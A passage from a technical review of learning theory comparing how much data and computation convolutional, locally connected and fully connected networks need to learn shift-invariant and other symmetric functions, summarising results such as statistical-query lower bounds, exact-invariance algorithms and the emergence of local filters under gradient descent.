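examples to reduce the squared error to a fraction ε of what always answering 0 would give. For 100 inputs and an ε of 10%, that is 4,634 examples. A convolutional network needs at most 100.

The label that compares the two halves is not shift-invariant, because shifting the input by half its length swaps a and b and reverses the label. The convolutional network that learns it isn't invariant either, since it keeps separate totals for the two halves. Its advantage comes from applying the same small filter everywhere, whereas kernels need less data when they are made invariant.

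Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in which the label says whether the first colour channel has a larger sum of squares than the second. A shift only moves pixels within each channel, so it changes neither sum and the label is shift-invariant. One convolutional network had about 1,260 weights, not counting constants, and the largest fully connected one had about 131 million. The convolutional networks generalised consistently better than the fully connected ones, both on images of Gaussian noise and on photographs from CIFAR-10. The theorem covers only the noise images, because rotating photographs changes their distribution.

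### Which training methods have the symmetry

Whether a fully connected network ignores a change to its inputs depends on the optimiser, on the starting weights of the first layer and on any penalty on large weights. Li and colleagues list these combinations:

| Change to all inputs | Optimiser | Starting weights | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the signs of some entries | Adam, AdaGrad | Symmetric around zero | Any power of the weights' sizes |
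| Permuting the entries | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent, all from one distribution | Any power of the weights' sizes |
| Rotation | Gradient descent, also with momentum | Independent Gaussian | Sum of squares |
| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In the example with two weights, its first step moves every weight that has a non-zero gradient by the step size, 0.02. With the original inputs the weights become (0.02, 0.02), and the prediction for the test input is 0.02. With the rotated inputs they become (0.02, 0), and the prediction is 0.012. Rotating the inputs therefore changes the prediction, but permuting them still doesn't, because Adam applies the same rule to every weight.

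Li and colleagues prove a weaker bound for permutation-indifferent methods, using a different task. Each image is a ring of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, which are either neighbours or have one pixel between them. The learner has to say which, and the answer stays the same when the image is shifted around the ring. If no training image has a white pixel at position 6 or 7, swapping these positions leaves the training set unchanged but turns a test image with white pixels at 5 and 6 into one with white pixels at 5 and 7, so the learner can't tell which class either image belongs to. A permutation-indifferent method needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 25%, which is 308 for a ring of 3,072 pixels. For a two-layer convolutional network that fits its training data, 9 examples are enough to reach zero error with 99% probability.

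The weaker bound for Adam doesn't show that fully connected networks need fewer examples with Adam than with plain gradient descent, since the true requirement may be well above the bound. Neither bound applies when the training set contains shifted copies of the examples, because these copies carry information about which pixels are neighbours.

### A signal that moves

Convolutional networks differ from fully connected ones in both locality and weight sharing, and the tasks above can't show how much each contributes. Comparing both with a locally connected network separates the two effects. Each unit in a locally connected network receives only a small patch of the input, as in a convolutional network, but every position has its own weights.

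Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, compared all three designs. They objected that the earlier tasks depend on interactions between two halves of the input, whereas a cat in a photograph is a local pattern that can appear anywhere in an uninformative background. Their input therefore consists of k patches of d numbers each. One patch, picked at random, contains a fixed but unknown pattern, a vector of length 1, multiplied by the label, which is 1 or −1. Gaussian noise with variance σ² is added to every number in the input.

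The table gives the number of examples each network needs to reach a fixed error, omitting constants, logarithms and a factor of σ² common to all rows. The last column is for a 32 by 32 colour image divided into 64 patches of 4 by 4 pixels, so k = 64 and d = 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

| Network | Examples | k = 64, d = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least k²d | 196,608 |
| Locally connected | between kd and k(k + d) | 3,072 to 7,168 |
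| Convolutional | at most k + d | 112 |

A fully connected network has to find k patterns, one for each place where the signal can appear. Each example helps with only one of them, which contributes one factor of k to the number of examples needed. The architecture also doesn't specify which 48 of the 3,072 input numbers make up a patch, so the network has to search for each pattern in all kd dimensions. Even after it has found 63 of the 64 patterns, the only constraint on the last is that it is perpendicular to the others, which leaves 3,009 dimensions to search.

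A locally connected network has the patch locations built in but must learn k patterns of d numbers each. A convolutional network learns one shared pattern from every example, wherever the signal lies, so it should need about d examples. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k in their bound to the way they analyse gradient descent.

In this example, locality and weight sharing each reduce the data needed by a factor of at least 27. These reductions depend on the task having both properties, and it has them in a very clean form. The signal always fills exactly one patch, and the locally connected and convolutional networks have the right patch borders from the start, whereas a cat in a real image can lie across several patches.

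The upper bounds in the table come from a training method with two gradient steps. After the first step, the filter is only weakly aligned with the true pattern. In the example, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.19, again ignoring constants. The units then replace small responses with zero, which removes most patches that contain only noise. The second step uses the remaining responses to align the filter much more closely with the pattern.

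### Different symmetries for different designs

*Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Wang and Wu, 2023) had earlier separated the three designs with one of the tasks that Lahoti and colleagues criticised. The input is 4d Gaussian numbers, grouped in pairs. Each pair gives the square of its first number minus the square of its second. These differences are summed separately over each half of the input, and the target is the product of the two sums divided by d, with extreme values cut off.

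Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a fully connected network needs d² examples, a locally connected one d, and a convolutional one log² d. For d = 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, these are about a million, a thousand and a hundred examples.

Locality and weight sharing save data here by breaking different symmetries of training. Training a locally connected network is no longer symmetric under all rotations, because rotations can mix numbers from different patches. But the usual random starting weights don't distinguish the first number in a pair from the second, and swapping the two reverses the sign of one term in the target. The network therefore has to learn the right order separately for each of the 2d pairs, which takes order d examples. A convolutional network applies the same two weights to every pair, so it needs to learn the order only once.

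The lower bound for locally connected networks holds for both plain gradient descent and Adam, but the d² bound for fully connected networks holds only for plain gradient descent. Wang and Wu's upper bounds describe the network that best fits the data under a penalty on large weights, which gradient descent may not find.

The target, like the difference of sums of squares, is not shift-invariant. With d = 1, its value is (4 − 1) × (1 − 0) = 3 for the input (2, 1, 1, 0) but (0 − 4) × (1 − 1) = 0 for the shifted copy (0, 2, 1, 1).

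Deep convolutional networks can also learn functions that depend on a few fixed positions, although such functions are far from shift-invariant. With filters of width two and a stride of 2, a filter with weights (1, 0) keeps the first number of every pair, and one with weights (0, 1) keeps the second. Applying (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) in turn to eight numbers leaves {x₂, x₄, x₆, x₈}, then {x₄, x₈}, then x₄. Six weights can therefore select any one of eight positions, and 24 weights can select any one of 4,096. Wang and Wu prove that, under the same kind of penalty, order log² d examples are enough to learn functions of a few positions among d inputs, however far apart the positions are. In an experiment with 4,096 inputs and 400 examples, a small convolutional network trained with Adam and no penalty learned such functions, whereas a fully connected network and linear regression fitted the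 training data but did not generalise.

Weight sharing doesn't help when the relevant pattern always appears at the same position, because there is nothing to gain from applying the same filter elsewhere. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2020) studies labels that depend on a few consecutive input bits at one unknown location, and shows that locally connected networks, which don't share weights, can learn them just as convolutional ones can.

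### How fast the error falls with more data

Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, asked how the error shrinks as the number of examples n keeps growing. They used kernel regression with kernels that correspond to very wide networks with one hidden layer. The target is a sum of random functions, each of which depends on t neighbouring numbers in the input, and the learner's filters read s neighbouring numbers. If s is at least t, the squared error falls like

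$$n^{-\alpha/s},$$

where α measures how smooth the target is. The total length d of the input does not appear in the exponent. The calculation uses a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, under a mild condition on the smoothness of the kernel, and the researchers checked it against simulations.

Suppose α is 1 and the input has nine numbers. Halving the error then takes 2³ = 8 times as many examples if each filter reads three of the numbers, and 2⁹ = 512 times as many if each filter reads all nine, as in a fully connected network.

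Weight sharing lowers the error by a factor that does not depend on n, and it leaves the exponent unchanged. If the target uses the same function at every position, a locally connected kernel has to learn that function separately at each one, so it needs more examples than a convolutional kernel by a factor equal to the number of positions. With nine overlapping patches, the convolutional kernel needs a ninth of the data. For the same amount of data, its error is lower by a factor of 9<sup>1/3</sup>, or about 2.1. This agrees with the earlier kernel results, in which invariance multiplied the effective number of examples without changing the exponent. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) also concludes that locality changes the exponent, while shift invariance changes only the factor in front.

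This makes locality more valuable than weight sharing in the long run, but weight sharing still matters. For images with a thousand positions, a thousandfold reduction in the data needed can determine whether a dataset is large enough.

Locality alone also can't account for the success of convolutional networks on photographs. Favero and colleagues cite learning-curve exponents between 0.3 and 0.5 for leading networks on ImageNet. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour image reads 27 numbers, so an exponent of 0.3 would require an α of about 8, meaning a target function that can be differentiated four times. Real patches probably vary in far fewer than 27 directions, which would also raise the exponent. In tests on CIFAR-10, kernels with smaller filters had steeper learning curves, as the theory predicts.

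The exponent depends on the size of the learner's filters, even if the target uses smaller patches, because a fixed kernel can't learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. If the filters are smaller than the target's patches, the error eventually stops falling, however much data is added. Networks that learn their own features can do better than fixed kernels. Favero reports later work on data in which large features consist of smaller ones, as sentences consist of phrases. On this data, the number of examples that deep networks needed grew polynomially with input length rather than exponentially.

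### What changes when the filters themselves learn

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, track two-layer networks with trainable filters throughout training. A fixed convolutional network, the teacher, produces the labels, and a convolutional or locally connected student learns from them, with a new example at every step. The input has P positions with D numbers each, where D is very large, much like the deeper layers of a real network, which have few positions and many channels.

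If the positions are statistically independent, the locally connected student's error follows exactly the same path as the convolutional student's, but P times more slowly, because at each step every position corrects the shared filter, while only one position corrects each separate filter. Earlier theories gave this factor only as a bound or in the limit of many examples. Mori and Weber also cite Waber and colleagues (2026), who found that either weight sharing or data augmentation reduced the number of examples needed by a factor equal to the number of patches.

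The size of the filter mattered less in this model. A convolutional student whose filter is as wide as the teacher's needs a number of examples proportional to D, or to D log D if its filter is wider. A wider filter can hold the teacher's pattern at several equally good offsets, and at first the student learns a blurred compromise between them. Its error then stays on a plateau until small random differences in its starting weights, of relative size 1/√D, have grown enough for one offset to dominate. Because the differences grow exponentially, this takes a time proportional to log D. This result compares shared filters of different widths, so it doesn't contradict the much larger savings from locality over fully connected networks.

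Weight sharing can lose its advantage when the positions are correlated, as they are in photographs. When the labels are noisy, training with a constant step size never fully converges, so some error remains. Mori and Weber's formulas give a remaining error 3.2 times as large for the convolutional student as for the locally connected one, for six positions with a correlation of 0.5 between any two, a teacher with weights of standard size, and the same small step size for both students. An error in the shared filter affects all the positions in a similar way, so its effects add up, while the effects of errors in separate filters partly cancel out.

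The comparison changes if each student uses its best step size. The locally connected student then does better in short training runs with strong correlations, and the convolutional one does better in long runs because it can use a smaller step size. Unlike in this model, correlations in real images weaken with distance.

Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, found an advantage of locality that doesn't depend on the target. They start from the fact that gradient descent with step size η can't settle in a minimum of the loss whose curvature exceeds 2/η. On the loss λw²/2, which has curvature λ, each step multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so w overshoots the minimum by more at every step.

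In a two-layer network, this limit on curvature also limits the weights, much more tightly for units that respond to many training inputs than for units that respond to few. A unit that responds to a single example is almost unconstrained, and a network with enough such units can memorise its training set. When inputs lie on a sphere in many dimensions, as normalised images roughly do, a hyperplane can separate almost any one of them from all the others, so a fully connected network can memorise them while staying within the limit.

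Units that read small patches can't do this so easily. The patches from all the training images lie close together in a space of few dimensions, so a unit that responds to one usually responds to many others. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between training and test error shrinks roughly like n<sup>−1/6</sup> when patches are small relative to the whole input. Halving the gap would take about 64 times as many examples. This is a weak guarantee, but the corresponding one for fully connected networks becomes vacuous. Their main theorem assumes weight sharing for convenience, and they prove a similar result without it.

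Small patches are not enough by themselves to ensure good generalisation. Liang and colleagues take three numbers that lie on a sphere and put two zeros after each, making an input of nine numbers. If each unit reads three neighbouring numbers, every patch has the form (t, 0, 0) and varies in a single direction. If each unit instead reads every third number, one of the patches contains all three original numbers and so varies over the whole sphere. They also construct datasets in which a cut can isolate individual patches, so that a network with small patches fits any labels perfectly without exceeding the curvature limit. The patches of CIFAR-10 photographs were concentrated and hard to isolate.

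The lower bounds of Li and colleagues apply to trained fully connected networks of any depth, but most guarantees that gradient descent succeeds with a convolutional network are for two-layer networks. In a deep network, the inputs to every layer after the first keep changing during training. Liang and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

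## Does invariance make learning computationally easier?

Training can fail to find a function even when there are enough examples to determine it. Suppose a function takes 20 binary digits and outputs whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd. There are 1,048,576 possible sets of positions, and 25 random examples usually rule out all but one. But if there are twelve secret positions, a rule that uses only eleven of them is right exactly half the time. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and here a partly correct set of positions is no more accurate than guessing.

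### Learning from noisy averages

Proving that no method can solve a learning task quickly usually requires unproved assumptions from complexity theory or cryptography, so theorists often study restricted learners. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns published in 1998, the learner receives averages over the whole distribution of examples and never sees individual ones. For each query, it chooses a function g(x, y) of an input and its answer, with values between −1 and 1, and is given the average of g with an error of up to a tolerance τ. The difficulty of a task is the number of queries needed at a given tolerance. A learner can estimate these averages from random examples, and about 106,000 are enough to answer one query to within 0.01 with 99% probability.

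A correlational query is the special case that asks only for the average of y times some function of x. Gradient descent on the squared error needs nothing else. For a network N with a weight θ, the derivative of half the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[N(x)\,\partial_\theta N(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[y\,\partial_\theta N(x)\big].$$

The first term does not involve the answers, and the second is a correlational query. Training 1,000 weights for 1,000 steps therefore takes a million queries.

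In the example with secret positions, the rules for any two different sets agree on exactly half of all strings. The correct answers therefore have zero correlation with those from any wrong set, however close it is to the right one, so a learner that relies on such averages has to test the sets more or less one at a time. An algorithm that uses individual examples can avoid this by treating each one as a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and solving for the secret positions by elimination.

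### How far invariance reduces the number of queries

Kiani, Le and colleagues (2024), in *On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, applied this model to invariant functions. For yes-or-no functions of n binary digits that are invariant to a group, they proved that a learner needs at least τ²/(2P) queries to get its error below 25%, where

$$P = \sum_{O}\left(\frac{|O|}{2^n}\right)^2$$

is the probability that two random strings fall in the same orbit O. If the strings lie in different orbits, an invariant function's value at one puts no constraint on its value at the other. The smaller P is, the less each query can reveal.

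| Invariance | 1/P for 20 digits | 1/P for 100 digits | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 2<sup>n</sup> |
| Cyclic shifts | 52,455 | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 2<sup>n</sup>/n |
| Permutations | 8 | 18 | √n |

An orbit under cyclic shifts contains at most n of the 2<sup>n</sup> binary strings of length n, so two random strings almost never share one. Orbits under permutations can be much larger. With 20 digits, the 184,756 strings that contain ten 1s form a single orbit, which is 18% of all strings. There are 21 permutation orbits in this case, but the figure for permutations is 8 because the smallest orbits hardly affect the error. A learner can make one query for each common number of 1s, and only about √n numbers are common.

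The same group can help much less with other inputs. There are 2<sup>225</sup> possible directed graphs on 15 nodes if nodes can link to themselves. Renumbering the nodes of one graph produces at most 15!, or 1.3 trillion, versions of it, so 1/P is still more than 10<sup>55</sup>.

These bounds don't yet show whether learning is hard because of the computation or because of the number of examples needed. Any method needs tens of thousands of examples to learn an arbitrary shift-invariant function of 20 binary digits. Showing that computation is the obstacle requires a class of functions that a few examples can determine.

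### Small invariant networks that are hard to learn

Kiani and colleagues found such classes among the functions that small invariant networks compute. In the first class, the inputs are random directed graphs with n nodes, in which each possible link is present with probability one half. Each function has a secret set of numbers, and the answer is yes if an odd number of nodes have a count of outgoing links in that set. For example, if three nodes have 1, 1 and 2 outgoing links and the secret set is {1, 2}, all three nodes qualify and the answer is yes. A secret bit may also reverse all the answers. Renumbering the nodes doesn't change the answer.

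A graph network with one round of message passing can compute this. Each node adds up a 1 for every outgoing link to get its number of links, d. The network then sums max(0, d + 1), max(0, d), max(0, d − 1) and so on over all nodes. In the example, the sums are 7, 4, 1 and 0. Combining these sums gives the number of nodes with each number of links: 7 − 2 × 4 + 1 = 0 nodes with no links, 4 − 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 nodes with one, and 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 node with two. The next layer adds up the counts that belong to the secret set and passes the total through a zigzag function made of ReLU units, which is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones.

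In a large random graph with n nodes, the most common numbers of links per node are near n/2, and about √n nodes have each of these numbers. Whether that count of nodes is even or odd is almost an independent coin toss, so the task contains the problem of finding the secret positions. Kiani and colleagues proved that the number of queries needed to learn it grows exponentially with some power of n. But for 15 nodes the secret has only 17 bits, and Gaussian elimination could find a rule that works on typical graphs from a few dozen examples.

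The second class consists of functions on graphs whose nodes each carry d numbers. Each function depends on a secret plane in the space of these numbers. Within the plane, 2k ReLU units point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, with alternating signs. The alternating signs cancel every component of degree below k, so functions with nearly perpendicular planes are almost uncorrelated. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many planes that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A learner limited to correlational queries therefore needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or at least one extremely precise query.

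The same functions, averaged over a group that reorders the n input positions, give a bound for convolution-like networks. With cyclic shifts, the averaged network is a single convolutional layer with filters as wide as the input, followed by pooling. The lower bound on the number of correlational queries has the form

$$\frac{2^{\,n^{c}}}{|G|^2}$$

for some constant c > 0, again unless one query is extremely precise. For 1,000 positions, shift invariance lowers the bound by a factor of at most a million, which does little against exponential growth. Some architectures average over fewer transformations, for example by sorting the input first. For a broad family of these, Kiani and colleagues proved a weaker bound that still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

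They also trained networks on small cases. A graph network with three message-passing layers could not fit 225 training graphs of 15 nodes, and changing the optimiser made almost no difference. A convolutional network with three layers of 100 channels fitted 500 training inputs of 50 numbers but failed on new ones. The targets were simple in the sense that 17 bits specify the graph target and 97 numbers fix the secret directions in the convolutional one. Each experiment used only one input size and one training-set size, so the results cannot show that the difficulty grows exponentially. The convolutional network might also have succeeded with more data.

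These lower bounds are worst-case results. No efficient method of the restricted kind can learn every function that a small invariant network can compute, but theorists constructed the hard functions specifically to make methods that rely on averages fail. Kiani and colleagues conclude that natural data probably don't look like the output of an arbitrary invariant network, and that guarantees of successful learning will need further assumptions. Such guarantees exist for narrower classes, including networks with a single convolutional filter, and for the moving-pattern task of Lahoti and colleagues.

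### Using the answers more than once

Some invariant functions are hard to learn with correlational queries but easy with general ones. For example, suppose the inputs are 100 numbers drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and the target is y = u₃u₇u₉, where u<sub>i</sub> = 2|x<sub>i</sub>| − 1, so the signs of the inputs don't matter. The target has zero correlation with u₃ and with u₃u₇. Only the full product correlates with it, and there are 161,700 possible triples to try. However, the average of y²u<sub>i</sub>² is 1/45 for the three relevant variables and 1/81 for all others, so 100 queries about y² identify them.

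Alexandr Andoni and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for sparse polynomials (those with few terms) in 2014, and Kiani and colleagues extended it to invariant polynomials. Learning a polynomial of degree d with k terms in n invariant quantities takes at least about n<sup>d</sup> correlational queries, while the algorithm needs about kn² log n general queries.

Kiani and colleagues describe these polynomials as learnable, "but not by gradient descent", which goes further than the proof. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, note that correlational bounds do not strictly cover gradient descent that reuses examples. For instance, a single unit σ(w·x) could start with w at zero and take two steps on the same example. The first step makes w proportional to yx, so w·x is proportional to y.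 The second step multiplies y by the slope of σ at w·x, which also depends on y. The update therefore contains a non-linear function of y, much as if the learner had squared it.

Lee and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained in this way, one layer at a time, can learn any polynomial of a single weighted sum of d inputs from about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their simulation with a cubic target, training on fresh examples at every step made no progress even with more than d² examples, while taking repeated steps on one batch succeeded with about d examples. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) obtains the same result for polynomials as part of a more general analysis. These results are for fully connected networks, and nobody has yet shown the same for the sparse invariant polynomials.

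Reusing examples in this way does not overcome the bound for graphs. If yes and no are coded as 1 and −1, the square of the answer is always 1, and any other function of the answer likewise adds no information beyond the answer itself. The graph bound therefore covers general queries as well as correlational ones. It does not cover gradient descent that processes one example at a time, which, as *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) notes, falls outside the statistical query model. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon have shown that such training, on a specially designed network, can carry out any efficient algorithm, though we can infer little from this about ordinary networks.

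For functions on sets, Zweig and Bruna (2023) proved in *Symmetric Single Index Learning* that gradient descent, in the limit of tiny steps and unlimited data, can make a Deep Sets network learn a function of one weighted sum of power sums. Learning time depends on the lowest power at which that weighted sum enters the target, and is shortest when the target has a linear part. The assumptions are strong. Training changes only the middle layer, the loss uses partial knowledge of the target, and the inputs are complex numbers with a special distribution. Zweig and Bruna knew of no other proof that gradient-based training learns symmetric functions.

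### Exact invariance in polynomial time

In kernel regression, averaging the kernel over all |G| transformations saves data, but it takes |G| evaluations for every pair of examples, and 20 elements have 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> permutations. Averaging over a random sample of transformations takes far fewer evaluations. Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, proved that, under mild conditions, averaging a function over a number of transformations proportional to log |G| makes it approximately invariant, while exact invariance by averaging takes a number proportional to |G|. For the permutations of 20 elements, the natural logarithm of |G| is about 42.

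Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time*, found a way to achieve exact invariance without going through every transformation. (Polynomial time means that computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) If a function is unchanged by two transformations, it is also unchanged by any combination of them. Every permutation can be built by combining two operations, swapping the first two elements and shifting every element one place, with the last moving to the front. Invariance to these two operations therefore guarantees invariance to all permutations, and invariance to the second alone guarantees invariance to all cyclic shifts. A finite group of |G| transformations needs at most log₂ |G| such conditions.

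The algorithm writes the unknown function as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, such as polynomials on a sphere or sines and cosines on a circle. It estimates each coefficient by averaging y times the basis function over the examples. Each invariance condition gives a set of linear equations for the coefficients, and the algorithm moves the estimates to the nearest values that satisfy all the equations. For example, a linear function of three numbers might have estimated weights of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.6. Invariance to swapping the first two numbers requires their weights to be equal, and invariance to moving the numbers around a ring requires all three weights to be equal, so the nearest solution is 0.9 for each.

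This method is not a neural network, and it uses the data only through correlational queries. It is consistent with the lower bounds because it assumes a smooth target, with more derivatives than half the dimension of the inputs. If the inputs filled a space of 1,024 dimensions, the target would need more than 512 derivatives. The algorithm also requires a known group, inputs spread fairly evenly over a curved space without edges, and an efficient way to calculate how each transformation acts on the basis functions.

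The proof guarantees that the algorithm is exactly invariant and that its error shrinks at the same rate as that of kernel regression without invariance, but not that it needs less data. The algorithm keeps only as many coefficients as a learner without invariance could estimate, although an invariant learner could use the same data to reach higher degrees. In a test with ten inputs and a target that did not depend on their signs, its error was of the same order as that of kernel regression, whose predictions were not invariant.

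*Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues, 2026) removed the dependence on the size of the group, which can now be infinite. The algorithm draws random transformations and keeps one only if it changes some function that all the transformations kept so far leave unchanged. Each one kept removes at least one dimension from the space of remaining functions, so with r basis functions the algorithm keeps at most r transformations. For shifts of a periodic signal by any distance, a single random shift is almost always enough.

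If a fixed, finite set of basis functions can represent the target, the 2026 method also achieves the full reduction in the data needed. There are 1,750 independent polynomials of degree up to 3 on a sphere in 20 dimensions, but only 5 that are permutation-invariant, so the error is proportional to 5/n instead of 1,750/n. It is not known whether any polynomial-time method can achieve the best possible rate for general smooth targets.

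### When the symmetry is unknown

The 2026 paper also covers a learner that knows a large finite group G but not which of its transformations leave the target unchanged. The algorithm draws transformations from G at random. For each one, it compares the held-out error of an unconstrained estimate with that of an estimate constrained to be invariant to the transformation, and keeps the transformation if the constraint does not noticeably raise the error. With high probability, the transformations it keeps generate H, the group of all transformations in G that leave the target unchanged. The regression then proceeds as before.

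The proof assumes that the target is drawn at random from the functions invariant to H, which excludes targets that are almost invariant to a larger group. It also requires H to be a substantial fraction of G, because the method finds elements of H by drawing at random from G. The number of draws is proportional to log |G| divided by this fraction. Suppose reordering 20 elements leaves the target unchanged only if the first ten stay in the first half. Such reorderings are one in 184,756 of all permutations, so finding them takes about 8 million draws, ignoring constants. The 20 cyclic shifts are only one in 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> of all permutations, far too rare for this method to find.

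## Can a network find shift structure from data alone?

A fully connected network is given no candidate symmetries to test, so it can learn shift structure only by adjusting its weights through gradient descent. If it did learn this structure, its first layer would resemble a convolution. Each unit would have large weights only in a small neighbourhood of the input, and units at different positions would have the same pattern of weights and together cover the whole input. For example, on a ring of six positions, the filter $y_i = x_i + 2x_{i+1}$ has six units, each with weights 1 and 2 on adjacent inputs, starting at a different position. The hidden units of a trained network have no fixed order, so researchers have to sort them by position to see this pattern.

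### A task that produces local filters

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, found a classification task on which plain gradient descent produces all of these features. To make each input, they drew a random smooth Gaussian pattern on a 28 by 28 grid with wrap-around edges, multiplied it by a gain factor, and passed every pixel through an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. A high gain turns the smooth pattern into light and dark patches with sharp edges.

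The two classes differ only in correlation length, the distance over which pixels resemble each other, which is 2.8 pixels in the class with small patches and 5.6 in the class with large ones. Before the S-shaped function is applied, two pixels five places apart in a row have a correlation of 0.04 in the first class and 0.45 in the second. Shifting the images leaves the distribution of each class exactly the same.

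The network had 100 hidden units, each connected to all 784 pixels, and received a new random image at every step. It classified more than 98% of images correctly. About half of its units ended with large weights in only one small region, and these units detected the class of images with large patches. The weights of the other units formed waves across the whole image, and those units detected the class with small patches.

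Ingrosso and Goldt measured how local a unit is by its inverse participation ratio,

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2},$$

which is 1/m for a unit with m equal weights and zeros elsewhere. A unit that reads all 784 pixels equally scores 0.0013, and one that reads a patch of 25 pixels scores 0.04. The ratio rose during training for the local units and stayed small for the waves.

Tiling was easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs. In a network with 301 hidden units and inputs of 100 numbers, the local filters covered the whole ring. Five of them, picked at random and moved to a common centre, had nearly the same shape. They also strongly resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The shape of those convolutional filters was almost the same at widths of 9 and 59 numbers. The fully connected network only approximates weight sharing because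 its filters are not constrained to be identical.

### Why the inputs must not be Gaussian

For the control experiment, Ingrosso and Goldt drew images from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the original images of each class. The covariance measures how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, so the control images are as shift-invariant as the originals, but they look blurry. A network of the same size was almost as accurate on them, but all its units learned combinations of waves instead of local filters. Shift-invariant data are therefore not enough to produce convolution-like filters.

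To find the cause, Ingrosso and Goldt analysed a single unit with a cubic activation function, trained in very small steps. Leaving out the sum over the two classes, its weights change according to

$$\dot w_i = a\sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j + b\sum_{j,k,l} \Delta T_{ijkl}\,w_j w_k w_l,$$

where C is the covariance and a and b are coefficients. ΔT, the fourth-order cumulant, is the average product of four pixels minus the value it would have for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. For Gaussian inputs ΔT is zero and only the covariance matters. Multiplying by a shift-invariant covariance is itself a convolution, which strengthens or weakens each wave without mixing it with others. The waves that grow fastest win, and a wave has no particular location.

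The ΔT term pushes the weights towards a response whose distribution is far from a bell curve. At high gain, pixels are close to one of two values, so a filter that fits inside one patch also has a response near one of two values. A filter spread over many patches sums many almost independent contributions, so its response approaches a bell curve. Excess kurtosis, which measures this difference, is 0 for a bell curve, −2 for two equally likely values, and −2/n for a sum of n independent terms of this kind. A filter covering 20 patches would have an excess kurtosis of only −0.1.

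When Ingrosso and Goldt removed the ΔT term from the equation, the unit stayed spread out at every gain. With the term included, it became more local as the gain increased. They also decomposed ΔT into a sum of components, each built from a single vector. The leading vectors were local bumps, and the width of the learned filter closely followed the width of these bumps as the correlation length changed.

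The order of events in training fits this explanation. A theory that treats the inputs as Gaussian accurately predicted a small network's test error for about the first 100 steps per input dimension, then failed just as the weights became local. The analysis doesn't explain tiling, which requires a theory of how several units push one another apart.

### How this fits with the lower bounds

Li and colleagues' lower bounds on the number of examples a fully connected network needs do not rule out Ingrosso and Goldt's result, which used far more examples. In the tiling experiments, Ingrosso and Goldt trained on 100,000 examples per input dimension, or 10 million for inputs of 100 numbers. For inputs of that length, the lower bound on Li and colleagues' regression task, which is a different task, is only a few thousand examples. Ingrosso and Goldt did not measure the smallest number of examples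 that produces local filters.

The rotation symmetry behind those bounds also holds here, so any preference for neighbouring pixels has to come from the data, not the training method. The independent Gaussian noise that Li and colleagues used contains no information about the pixel grid, but sharp-edged patches show which pixels are neighbours.

Extracting this information takes many examples because it lies in products of four pixels. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 different products of two pixels and about 16 billion products of four. Shift invariance makes many of their averages equal, but a fully connected network does not have this constraint built in. In simulations, the components of ΔT became local only when the dataset was large enough.

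### Earlier attempts with photographs

Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues reported in 2019 that gradient descent alone does not reach convolutional solutions on real photographs when it starts from a randomly initialised fully connected network. Researchers then combined gradient descent with methods that favour networks with few connections.

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, compared networks that differed only in their first layer, which was very wide. After each gradient step, his method, β-LASSO, moves every weight a little towards zero and sets those below a threshold to exactly zero. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through the training data.

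| First layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fully connected | 78.6% |
| Fully connected, trained with β-LASSO | 85.2% |
| Locally connected | 85.9% |
| Convolutional | 87.1% |

Locality accounts for 7.2 points of the 8.4-point gap between the fully connected and convolutional layers, and β-LASSO recovered most of that. Ordinary gradient descent produced dense fully connected filters with similar weights on neighbouring pixels. β-LASSO produced local filters that skipped some pixels within each neighbourhood, perhaps because adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information. The method contains no information about images, but Neyshabur also used data augmentation, which can reveal which pixels are neighbours.

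Neyshabur left weight sharing to future work because encouraging weights to be equal is not enough unless the pattern of equalities is also simple. This follows from a bound on generalisation that is tighter for networks that take fewer bits to describe, where the description has to include which weights are equal. Suppose 1,000 connections use only nine different values. If the pattern has no structure, recording which connection uses which value takes about 3,170 bits, which saves little over 1,000 separate weights of a few bits each. For a convolution, one short rule describes the whole pattern.

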